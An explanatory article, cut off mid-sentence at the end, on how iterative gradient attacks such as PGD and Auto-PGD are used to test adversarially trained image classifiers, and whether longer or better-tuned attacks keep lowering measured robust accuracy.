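# Whether stronger iterative attacks keep improving against adversarially trained models

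## How iterative attacks and adversarial training work

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool by training it on inputs that an attack has altered, within a fixed limit, to raise the model's error. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. They test the trained model by attacking it, usually with an iterative attack, which builds up its alteration over many small steps. This test can never rule out that an attack with more steps or a better method might find failures the first one missed. Often the extra effort finds few more, and researchers disagree about whether that is because few failures remain or because the attacks stop making progress too early.

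### The classifier and the attacker's limits

CIFAR-10, a common test set, holds small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. A classifier turns that list into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, write the cross-entropy loss as minus the logarithm of the probability on the true class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

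The loss is only a loose indicator of whether the model's answer is correct. With ten classes, the answer is always right when the loss is below 0.69, because the true class then has more than half the probability, and always wrong when the loss is above 2.30. Between those values, correctness depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other nine classes. An attack can therefore raise the loss considerably without changing the answer.

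Any claim about robustness needs a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the usual threat model for image classifiers, the attacker wants any wrong answer, knows the whole network, including its weights, and may change each colour value (for short, each pixel) by at most a perturbation budget, written ε. This is a limit in the maximum norm, which measures an alteration by its largest single change. With a budget of 8, a pixel of value 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108, and all the other pixels may also change by up to 8 at the same time. For an image with 3,072 colour values, the allowed region is a box in 3,072 dimensions with the clean image at its centre.

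A budget of 8 is about 3% of the pixel range. Many papers write it as 8/255, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls it the standard choice. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as precise enough to study. They also think a model that fails within these limits will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers.

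### One step and many steps

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for every pixel how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value goes up. One backward pass through the network computes all of it. With x for the image, y for its true class, θ for the network's weights and L for the loss, the altered image is

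x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, +1 or −1, and discards its size. Under the maximum norm, this gives the best possible step as long as the loss behaves linearly. The norm limits each pixel separately, so every pixel should move the full distance ε in whichever direction increases the loss, even if the increase is slight. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the score shifts by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. FGSM is exact for logistic regression, which is a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, and raised the error to 99% with ε set to a quarter of the pixel range.

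Deep networks are not linear over the whole box of allowed perturbations, so the gradient at the clean image describes the loss only nearby. FGSM uses that gradient to jump all the way to a corner of the box. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) identifies the same weakness, in that a single jump of fixed size leaves most of the allowed region unexplored.

The remedy is to take smaller steps and compute the gradient afresh after each. Kurakin and colleagues did this from the clean image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a random point in the box, and their version, projected gradient descent or PGD, became the standard iterative attack. ("Descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss.) Its update is

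xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside. When the region is a box, the projection clips each pixel separately. For example, if a pixel's original value was 100 and it can change by at most 8, a step of 2 from 107 gives 109, which the projection clips to 108.

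With a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, a pixel starting from its clean value needs 4 steps to reach the edge of the box. A random start may put it at the opposite edge, 16 away, where it needs 8 steps and a 7-step attack falls short. If the starting values are uniformly random, about one pixel in eight starts too far away to reach the edge in 7 steps, even if its gradient never changes sign. Each change of sign wastes two steps, one moving away from the edge and one moving back.

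Very short attacks are therefore weak for a reason unrelated to the network under attack. Studies still use attacks that are too short. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers, had found that PGD did less damage than one-step FGSM, which should not happen. The cause was a step size of 0.01. Ten such steps move a feature by at most 0.1, well short of a budget such as 0.3. PGD grew steadily stronger as the step size increased, and it overtook FGSM at 0.05.

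A common safeguard is to set the step size to α = 2.5ε/T, where T is the number of steps. The attack can then travel 2.5ε in total. Since the box is only 2ε wide, the attack can reach the boundary from any starting point with some movement left over. Mądry and colleagues used this rule with 100 steps, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still uses it. For ε = 8 and T = 10, the rule gives a step size of 2, and *The Shape of Events* (2026) trains its adversarial baseline with these settings.

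### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem inside another:

minimize over θ the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The part in brackets is the inner maximization, in which the attacker looks for the allowed change δ with the highest loss. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the images the attacker altered. In practice the two alternate. PGD alters a batch of images with the weights held fixed, and then the training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those images. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 at a budget of 8, so each weight adjustment takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. They ran the attack once per image because the next pass through the data uses a new random start anyway.

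Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, justifies alternating between attacking the model and training it. It shows that, for a smooth loss, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes that the attacker has solved the inner problem exactly, which PGD does not guarantee, and common networks are not perfectly smooth. The case for using the method in practice therefore rests on experiments.

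How well the attacker does during training matters a great deal. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network in three ways and measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8:

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM inputs | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD inputs | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

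The network trained on FGSM inputs did better on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones but failed completely against PGD, because it had fitted the narrow set of alterations that FGSM produces. The network trained on PGD inputs lost about 8 points of clean accuracy and was 45.8% accurate under the longest attack. Its drop from 50.0% to 45.8% is hard to interpret because 20 steps of size 2 can cross the box but 7 cannot. These figures are from 2017. Among the robust CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) compares, accuracy at the same budget ranges from 27% to 64% under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, and clean accuracy ranges from 82% to 94%.

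### Ways to strengthen an attack

An attacker with a fixed perturbation budget can still change the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts, the starting point and the attack objective. These changes have different effects, and a model that withstands one may fail against another.

An attack needs more steps when the budget is larger and fewer when the step size is larger. At a budget of 8 and a step size of 1, Carlini and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 steps to be enough in most cases, though they cite one case that took a million. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) allowed PGD 1,000 steps per image against twelve robust models. On each model, half of the images that PGD fooled took about 3 steps or fewer.

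Step size sets how finely the attack can search. When PGD uses a fixed step size, each point determines the next, so if the attack returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same loop indefinitely. Doldo and colleagues traced one run on a CIFAR-10 model that began alternating between two points after 845 steps. Once that happens, more steps of the same size are useless, but a smaller step size may still raise the loss.

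A restart runs the attack again on the same image from another random point. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues attacked their network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 40 steps from one start, and its accuracy was 93.2%. Accuracy fell to 91.8% with 100 steps, to 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 starts, and to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts. The difference between adding steps and adding restarts is larger in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), where lengthening the attack to 100 steps lowered an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator then combined 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%. That figure comes from only 1,000 images, so chance could shift it by a point or two either way but probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The attack also took up to 100,000 gradient computations per image.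 Restarts help much less when the total number of steps is small. With 500 steps per image in all, Doldo and colleagues jumped to a new random start whenever PGD fell into a loop, which lowered accuracy by at most a further third of a point on seven models.

Attacks differ in where they start as well as in how many times they restart. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues that purely random starting points waste effort, and that most attacks overestimate robustness even with many steps. Some attacks start outside the box of allowed perturbations, at an image the model already misclassifies, and move towards the clean image.

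The attack objective is the quantity that the attack tries to increase. This is usually cross-entropy, and the main alternative is the gap between the score of a wrong class and the score of the true one. Switching to the score gap did not strengthen the attack on Mądry and colleagues' 2017 CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps on the score gap and 45.8% after 20 steps on cross-entropy. The attacker can also target each wrong class in turn, which Carlini and colleagues say is sometimes more effective than a single attack that counts any wrong class as a success.

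### What a robust accuracy figure measures

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a given attack. Researchers would like to know the exact worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if no allowed change would fool the model. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on this figure. It can be too high because an attack may miss a change that would fool the model, but it can't be too low because each successful attack is itself an allowed change that fools the model.

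Checking every allowed change to an image is infeasible. Even with whole-number changes only, a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 options for each of its 3,072 values, so the number of allowed images can have about 3,780 digits. Exact verification methods avoid this enumeration but work only for some networks. For the rest, the practical approach is to run several attacks and keep the worst result for each image, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) does with 20-step PGD and three restarts. An extra attack can then only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy or leave it unchanged.

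Three questions about such an attack are easily confused: whether the loss has levelled off, whether robust accuracy has levelled off, and whether the attack has found the exact worst case. The loss can keep rising on images the model already gets wrong, which has no effect on accuracy. The average loss can also look flat while a few borderline images become misclassified. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack succeeds no more often than before. If an attack passes this test, more steps of the same kind would probably not help, but every run could still have stopped at a local maximum of the loss, with a higher one elsewhere in the box.

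Accuracy can stop falling as an attack takes more steps, even when a stronger attack would lower it much further. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined an ensemble of networks whose designers had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, at a perturbation budget of about 2.5. PGD cut that to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250. More steps didn't lower it further, so the attack had converged by the doubling test. Running the attack three times per image then reduced accuracy to 7%, and a different attack, which started from images the ensemble already misclassified, reduced it to zero after a few repeats. Because the defence was unusual, this case doesn't show how often such a large gap occurs with ordinary adversarially trained networks.

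One possible cause of a false plateau is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients fail to lead attacks to adversarial inputs that exist within the allowed perturbation limit. An attack that doesn't use the model's gradients, or that uses gradients from a similar model, may still find these inputs.

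## The view that extra attack steps soon stop helping

The simplest explanation of a plateau is that a few dozen steps of PGD already bring the loss close to the highest value any gradient-based attack will reach, so running a thousand steps adds little. Mądry and colleagues made this case in 2017 by studying the shape of the loss around individual images. Most of the later evidence comes from running much longer attacks and counting how many more images they fool.

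### Many peaks of similar height

In theory, the inner maximization could be very hard. A deep network's loss can have many peaks inside the box of allowed perturbations, so an attack that only climbs from its starting point may end on a low one. Earlier researchers had concluded that the problem was intractable and replaced the loss with its linear approximation, which leads to one-step attacks such as FGSM. Mądry and colleagues instead ran PGD from many starting points and looked at where it ended.

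They first ran the attack 20 times on each image, starting each run from a different random point in the box, and plotted the loss at every step. They used images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and tested both ordinarily trained and adversarially trained networks. The loss rose in much the same way in every run and flattened after a small number of steps. The runs also ended at similar values, especially on CIFAR-10. These final losses were far lower on the adversarially trained networks than on the ordinary ones.

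Twenty runs could easily miss a rare high peak in the loss, so Mądry and colleagues then took five images from each dataset and attacked each one from 100,000 random starts, continuing every run until its loss stopped rising. On the adversarially trained networks, the final losses lay in a narrow band, with none far above the rest.

The runs ended in very different places, so their agreement does not come from all of them reaching the same local maximum. Mądry and colleagues measured the distance and the angle between every pair of end points. The distances were close to those between two random points in the box, and the angles were close to 90 degrees. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the angle between two random directions is also nearly always within 3 degrees of 90.

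They also measured the loss along the straight line between pairs of end points. It was convex, highest at the two ends and lower in between, but even in the middle it stayed well above the loss at a random point in the box. One would expect such a dip between two separate peaks, though it doesn't prove that the end points are separate peaks, because the loss might stay high along some curved route between them.

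Overall, the loss has many local maxima of nearly the same height, so it hardly matters which one an attack reaches. Mądry and colleagues compare this to the common belief that training neural networks works because the training loss has many local minima of similar depth.

The experiments also help explain why one step is not enough. PGD found some perturbations that FGSM would miss because they pointed partly against the gradient at the clean image. PGD's perturbations also matched that gradient less closely as they grew larger.

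### The conjecture about gradient-based attacks

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from these results that no first-order attack will find much better maxima of the loss than PGD does. A first-order attack uses only first-order information about the loss, which in practice means its gradients with respect to the image. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD will also withstand every other first-order attack, and more steps or a cleverer update rule will help the attacker little.

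As further evidence, they attacked their MNIST network in several other ways. With 40 steps and one start, accuracy was 93.2% under ordinary PGD, 92.7% under a targeted version and about 94% under two versions that maximized a gap between class scores. The results are close, but the score-gap attacks also used PGD to maximize their objective, so the results are better evidence about the choice of attack objective than about whether a different first-order method could beat PGD.

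The conjecture also supports a proposal to define security against attackers limited to first-order methods. The proposal follows modern cryptography, which usually assumes an attacker with limited computing power. A cipher counts as secure if no attacker can break it in a feasible amount of time (formally, polynomial time), even though an attacker with unlimited time could. Mądry and colleagues suggest the limit to first-order methods because machine-learning researchers use them to solve the vast majority of their optimization problems, but they concede that the computational complexity of many of these problems is still poorly understood.

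The comparison with cryptography is loose. The cryptographic limit covers every algorithm that finishes within the allowed time, while limiting an attacker to gradients restricts the kind of information the attacker may use. An attacker who has all of the network's weights has no reason to use only gradients.

Mądry and colleagues caution that isolated peaks with much higher loss might still exist. Their experiments suggest only that first-order methods would have trouble finding them. If none of 100,000 uniformly random starts leads to a much higher peak, the starting points that do lead to one probably make up less than about 0.003% of the box's volume.

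A region that fills a tiny share of the box's volume can still be wide, because the box has so many dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, shortening every side of the box by just 0.4% leaves less than 1 in 100,000 of its volume. The random starts could therefore all miss a region that is wide in every direction. The test also covered only ten images.

### From loss to accuracy

These experiments measured the loss, but an attacker cares about how many images the model gets wrong. For most images, the narrow band of final losses lies entirely on one side of the point where the model's answer changes, so the outcome is the same whichever peak the attack reaches. For a borderline image, small differences between peaks can decide whether the attack succeeds.

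*Geometry Is Not Robustness* found the same early flattening on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, which consists of grayscale images of clothing. The average loss stopped rising before the end of a 20-step attack. The paper warns against judging robustness from such curves, because two adversarially trained networks had similar average losses at the last step (0.388 and 0.440) but robust accuracies of 8% and 68%.

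This comparison is misleading because the losses come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, while the accuracies come from attacks with a budget of 0.2. At a budget of 0.1, the two networks' accuracies were 73% and 75%, about as similar as their losses. The warning is still reasonable, but curves of accuracy against the number of steps are a more direct test.

Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with Mądry and colleagues' 7-step recipe and attacked it with increasing numbers of steps. Its accuracy was 51.2% at 7 steps, 47.6% at 20 and 47.2% at 100. The first drop is partly due to the 7-step attack's limited reach. Going from 20 steps to 100 lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Wang and Zhang also trained a network on a cruder attack with two steps of size 8. Its accuracy fell in almost the same way, from 50.5% at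 7 steps to 46.7% at 20 and 46.2% at 100.

The flattest curve comes from *MemLoss*, in which Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network on altered images from the current pass through the data and the one before it. The network's accuracy under attack was 52.23% at 40 steps and 52.10% at 1,000, a difference of 13 images out of 10,000. Accuracy didn't change between 500 and 1,000 steps. Twenty restarts of the 40-step attack lowered it slightly more, to 51.82%, with less computation than a single 1,000-step run.

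Accuracy levels off more slowly on larger images. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained networks on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, using 30-step attacks with a budget of 16. They then attacked the networks with up to 2,000 steps. The accuracy of their best network, which included extra blocks that smooth out noise in its internal features, fell from 55.7% at 10 steps to 45.5% at 100 and 42.6% at 2,000. Xie and colleagues observed that the attack's gains were diminishing between 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

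The table below compares these curves. The last column shows how many percentage points the model lost each time the number of steps doubled, excluding attacks too short to cross the box. The 100-step figure for the plain ImageNet network comes from Wang and Zhang, who retested the network.

| Model | Accuracy (steps) | Points lost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 7-step training (Wang and Zhang) | 51.2% (7), 47.6% (20), 47.2% (100) | 0.17 |
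| House numbers, same method (Wang and Zhang) | 43.2% (20), 42.1% (100) | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, reused images (Mahdi and colleagues) | 52.23% (40), 52.13% (200), 52.10% (500), 52.10% (1,000) | 0.03 |
| ImageNet, with denoising (Xie and colleagues) | 55.7% (10), 45.5% (100), 42.6% (2,000) | 0.67 |
| ImageNet, plain (Xie and colleagues) | 52.5% (10), 41.7% (100), 39.2% (2,000) | 0.58 |

All five curves flatten, but at different numbers of steps. On CIFAR-10, 100 steps of PGD lower accuracy nearly as much as longer runs of the same attack would. On ImageNet, accuracy after 100 steps is still about 3 points higher than after 2,000.

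The level at which a curve flattens also depends heavily on the attack. Xie and colleagues' attacks each aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class, which out of 1,000 classes usually looks nothing like the true one. Wang and Zhang attacked the plain ImageNet network without a target, so any wrong class counted as a success. The network's accuracy was 17.1% at 10 steps and 7.3% at 100, compared with 52.5% and 41.7% for random targets. The curve for random targets therefore levels off near 40% even though most of the images still classified correctly have adversarial versions within the budget.

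Some models hold up less well against long attacks. Wang and Zhang's own method trains on one-step attacks and also alters the labels. Under cross-entropy PGD, their best CIFAR-10 model was 66.9% accurate at 20 steps, 63.7% at 100 and 61.4% at 1,000. They describe the 1,000-step results as very close to those at 200 steps, but with a score-gap objective the drop between those two attacks was a full point, from 60.3% to 59.3%. That is several times what Mahdi and colleagues' model lost between 40 and 1,000 steps. (The figures for the shorter attacks are averages over three trained copies, so some of the difference may be noise.)

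Wang and Zhang think extra attack steps help little because adversarial training flattens the loss. On CIFAR-10 test images, the average squared size of the gradient was 395 for an undefended network and 3.8 for an adversarially trained one. With a smaller gradient, each PGD step raises the loss by less, even though the steps stay the same length because PGD uses only the gradient's sign.

### What happens during a long attack

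Accuracy curves combine thousands of separate attacks, but Doldo and colleagues looked at the individual runs in their 1,000-step tests of twelve models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. Five models were for ImageNet, three for CIFAR-10 and four for CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs to CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The attack budget was 4 for ImageNet and 8 for the other two datasets. Every run started at the clean image and used a step size of a quarter of the budget.

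When PGD succeeded, it needed a median of only 2 or 3 steps, and the averages ranged from about 3 to 8. With averages this low, late successes can't have been common. On the ImageNet models, where the averages were all below 4, at most 3% of the fooled images can have needed 100 steps or more.

Nearly all of the computation went to images that PGD never fooled. On one ImageNet model, the attack used 29.1 million gradient computations in total, of which roughly 35,000 went to the about 9,700 images it fooled.

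In Doldo and colleagues' figures for the seven CIFAR models, doubling the attack from 500 steps to 1,000 fooled no additional images on four of the models. On the other three, it fooled 1, 8 and 9 more, out of 10,000 test images each.

These counts include only the images on which PGD succeeded within 1,000 steps, so they leave out any image that only a different attack could fool. The low median therefore measures how quickly PGD succeeds when it does succeed, not how many failures it misses. Successful attacks are not always quick, either. On one of the Fashion-MNIST networks in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, the attack succeeded early on some images and only after many steps on others.

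### Why a cycle ends the run

On most of the images where PGD failed to fool the model, its runs eventually fell into a repeating cycle, which a fixed step size makes possible. Doldo and colleagues use these cycles to stop attacks early without changing the result.

An attack run that enters a cycle only revisits points that have already failed to fool the model, since the attack would have stopped at the first point that did. The run can therefore never succeed, even with unlimited steps.

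A cycle is certain to appear eventually. With a budget of 8, a step size of 2 and a start at the clean image, each colour value can only be at one of nine offsets from its original value (−8, −6 and so on up to 8). The attack can therefore reach only a finite number of points, so it must repeat one. But for a CIFAR-10 image the number of reachable points has more than 2,900 digits, so this counting argument doesn't explain why cycles appear within a few dozen steps.

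The explanation probably lies at the boundary of the box, where Doldo and colleagues found all the cycles they observed. Most colour values reach the edge of their allowed range and stay there, because the gradient keeps pushing them outwards and the projection keeps putting them back. Other values have a best position inside the range, but a fixed step jumps over it. If the best offset for a value is 5, for example, the attack moves it from 4 to 6, where the gradient points the other way, and then back to 4.

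Doldo and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between successive gradient signs settled near 0.7 in a two-point cycle on a CIFAR-10 model. For lists of +1s and −1s, a similarity of 0.7 means that 85% of the entries agree and 15% differ. About 460 of the 3,072 colour values were therefore still jumping back and forth at every step, and the rest were held at the edge.

On eight of the twelve models, the median run on unfooled images took between 33 and 88 steps to enter a cycle, depending on the model. Stopping at the first cycle cut the total number of steps for these models by about 90% or more. Two other models, one for ImageNet and one for CIFAR-10, had much higher medians of 578 and 442 steps.

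On the last two models, both for CIFAR-100, PGD almost never cycled within the 1,000-step limit. The average run on an unfooled image lasted 983 steps, and cycle detection saved less than 2% of the computation. Both models use adaptive smoothing, which aims to improve the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Without a cycle, there is no proof that a run is finished. Although PGD kept reaching new points, doubling the attack from 500 to 1,000 steps fooled only 9 more images on one model and 8 on the other.

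A cycle rules out success only for a run with that starting point, step size and attack objective. That run has tried only a tiny fraction of the allowed changes, so the cycle does not show that the image withstands every attack. A random restart would lead the attack to different changes, and a smaller step size could place the jumping values at positions that the cycle skips, such as the offset of 5 in the example. A run stuck in a cycle has not necessarily converged either, because a small allowed move might still raise the loss.

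Doldo and colleagues' comparison with RobustBench's AutoAttack figures gives some idea of how much PGD missed. Plain PGD came within 1 point of AutoAttack on four of the five ImageNet models. The difference was at most 3 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7 on CIFAR-100. In a test set of 10,000 images, a model can therefore classify hundreds correctly after 1,000 steps of PGD but misclassify them under a more varied attack.

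### Shortening attacks in practice

Some researchers now rely on the plateau to save computation. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested a new final layer for existing robust models and reduced the gradient attacks in AutoAttack from 100 steps to 40. Wang argues that vulnerable images usually fail within fewer steps and that more steps rarely break the robust ones. The shorter attacks miss some borderline images, and Wang estimates that the reported accuracies are about half a point higher than those on RobustBench.

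The half point can't be attributed to the shorter attacks alone. Wang also left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks and, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, tested only 2,500 of the 10,000 images. With a sample that size, chance alone typically shifts an accuracy of around 70% by about 0.8 points.

An error of this size matters little for the larger improvements Wang reports, such as 5.6 points for one CIFAR-10 model, but it matters more for two of the CIFAR-100 models, which improved by 0.4 and 0.8 points. Wang argues the comparisons are still fair because every model faced the same shortened attack, but that is true only if the shortening helps all of them equally.

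Xie and colleagues' ImageNet results include a misleading comparison of two models under a short attack. At 10 steps, a network they entered in a competition was 56.0% accurate, slightly better than their denoising network at 55.7%. At 100 steps it was worse, at 40.4% against 45.5%. A 40-step attack should distort comparisons much less than a 10-step one, which is too short to cross the box of allowed perturbations. This is less certain for Wang's new layer because, by Wang's own account, its gradients are a poor guide for ordinary attacks. Wang therefore also built attacks on substitute models with smoother gradients, but ran them at the reduced length too.

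## The view that attacks stall before they find the worst case

When one kind of attack is run for more steps, accuracy can level off because the attack has stalled, even though many of the remaining images are still vulnerable. In that case, a better method will lower accuracy further, but more steps will not. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame the fixed step size and cross-entropy loss of standard PGD. An attack can also target the wrong class or start from an unhelpful point. Each problem has a remedy, but most of the remedies help much less against networks trained with PGD than against other defences.

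### Adjusting the step size

An attack with large steps crosses the range of allowed perturbations quickly but jumps over peaks in the loss, while one with small steps can usually climb only the nearest peak. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using seven step sizes from a hundredth of the perturbation limit to twice the limit. With every step size, the loss flattened out below the level that their own attack, Auto-PGD, reached.

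Auto-PGD starts with large steps and shortens them when progress slows. The user chooses only the total number of steps. The first step size is twice the budget, so for a budget of 8 it is 16, enough to cross the whole box. In a 100-step run, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the attack objective.
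- The attack kept its step size at the last check and has not improved on its best value since.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point found so far and continues from there. The second condition lets it escape the cycles where PGD gets stuck. Each move also combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous movement, a technique called momentum. If every check leads to a halving, the step size falls from 16 to about 0.1 by the end of the run.

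Auto-PGD spreads its checks on whether to reduce the step size over the whole run, so a longer run spends more steps exploring. Its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. Extra steps therefore help Auto-PGD in a way they can't help PGD with a fixed step size.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks, giving each attack 100 steps and five restarts. The PGD versions used three step sizes, with and without momentum. With cross-entropy as the objective, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks, but only by a small margin on networks trained with PGD. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 44.81% under the best PGD version and 44.56% under Auto-PGD. On a 2019 network by Carmon and colleagues, who added unlabelled images to adversarial training, the figures were 61.79% and 61.47%. The difference was larger on Mądry and colleagues'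 MNIST network, where they were 90.29% and 89.40%.

Auto-PGD did worse than PGD with very large steps on some other defences. One of these was feature scattering, which also trains on altered images but doesn't use PGD to make them. Auto-PGD left that network with 62.03% accuracy, while PGD with a step size of twice the budget left it with 57.31%. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences make the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient attacks, and that very large steps work better because they act as a kind of random search.

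### Whether plain PGD beats Auto-PGD

Doldo and colleagues claim that plain PGD is often a stronger attack than Auto-PGD. They gave both attacks 500 steps per image on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, with cross-entropy as the objective. Accuracy was between 7 and 12 points lower under PGD than under Auto-PGD on four of the models, and 0.2 points lower on a fifth. On the other two, it was 0.5 and 1.2 points lower under Auto-PGD.

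One of the seven is the Carmon model, which Croce and Hein had also tested with the same budget and objective:

| Attack on the Carmon model | Croce and Hein | Doldo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, step size a quarter of the budget | 61.86% | 62.02% |
| Auto-PGD | 61.47% | 69.35% |

The PGD figures nearly agree, but the Auto-PGD figures differ by 7.9 points. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD fooled about 790 more of the 10,000 test images, far too many for different random starts to explain. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true value, so the lower figure is the better estimate. The most likely explanation is that something went wrong in how Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD, and the same problem may have affected the other large differences they reported.

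Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, ran Auto-PGD on a large CIFAR-100 model that appears to be the same one Doldo and colleagues tested, since the architecture and clean accuracy match. They measured 48.12% with only 100 steps. Doldo and colleagues had measured 48.41% for Auto-PGD and 48.19% for PGD, so the newer figure puts Auto-PGD ahead of PGD by 0.07 points.

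Doldo and colleagues fairly object that PGD could have used its 500 steps better in the original comparison by restarting at each cycle, though this made little difference in their own tests. On networks trained with PGD, Auto-PGD is probably only slightly stronger than PGD when both use cross-entropy. This is less certain for the two models with adaptive smoothing, where Doldo and colleagues found differences of about 11 points and nobody has published a comparable Auto-PGD figure.

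### When the gradient vanishes

Cross-entropy can also stop an attack before it has moved at all. If z is a class's score, p its probability and y the true class, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is

∇CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

When the model is almost certain of the true class, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the gradient is nearly zero. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. But once the true class's score leads the others by about 100, single-precision arithmetic rounds their probabilities to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD stays where it is.

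Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 can make an attack stall without changing the model's predictions. Croce and Hein found a similar problem in a 2019 network with 81.30% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. PGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 78.94% with every step size they tried. Dividing the scores by a constant restored the gradients, and the same attack then reduced accuracy much further.

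Their more general remedy is a new attack objective, the difference of logits ratio or DLR. ("Logits" is another word for the class scores.) It divides the gap between the true class and the best wrong class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_1st − z_3rd)

If the true class scores 5 and the next two classes score 3 and 1, DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves DLR at −0.5. The plain score gap, however, changes from −2 to −2,000, and the cross-entropy falls from 0.14 to zero. DLR is between −1 and 0 when the model is right and positive when it is wrong. The denominator uses the third-highest score because using the second-highest would make DLR equal −1 for every correctly classified image, giving the attack no gradient to follow.

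Changing the attack's objective makes only a modest difference on adversarially trained networks, and it doesn't always help the attacker. With Auto-PGD, switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on the Carmon model but raised it by 1.5 points on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. But accuracy fell from 67.8% to 36.6% on Wang and Zhang's best network, which they trained on one-step attacks with altered labels.

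### Pursuing the wrong class

An attack that maximizes the score gap targets whichever wrong class currently has the highest score. It may spend a whole run on a class that can't overtake the true one anywhere in the box, even though another class could overtake it in a different direction.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) uses a linear classifier with one input value and three classes to illustrate how PGD can stall. Raising the input brings the second class's score closer to the true class's without ever overtaking it, while lowering the input lets the third class win. The gap between the highest wrong score and the true class's score is therefore V-shaped, with a peak at each end of the allowed range. PGD climbs to whichever end is uphill from its starting point. It succeeds from half of all random starts, so at least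 one of two random starts succeeds 75% of the time.

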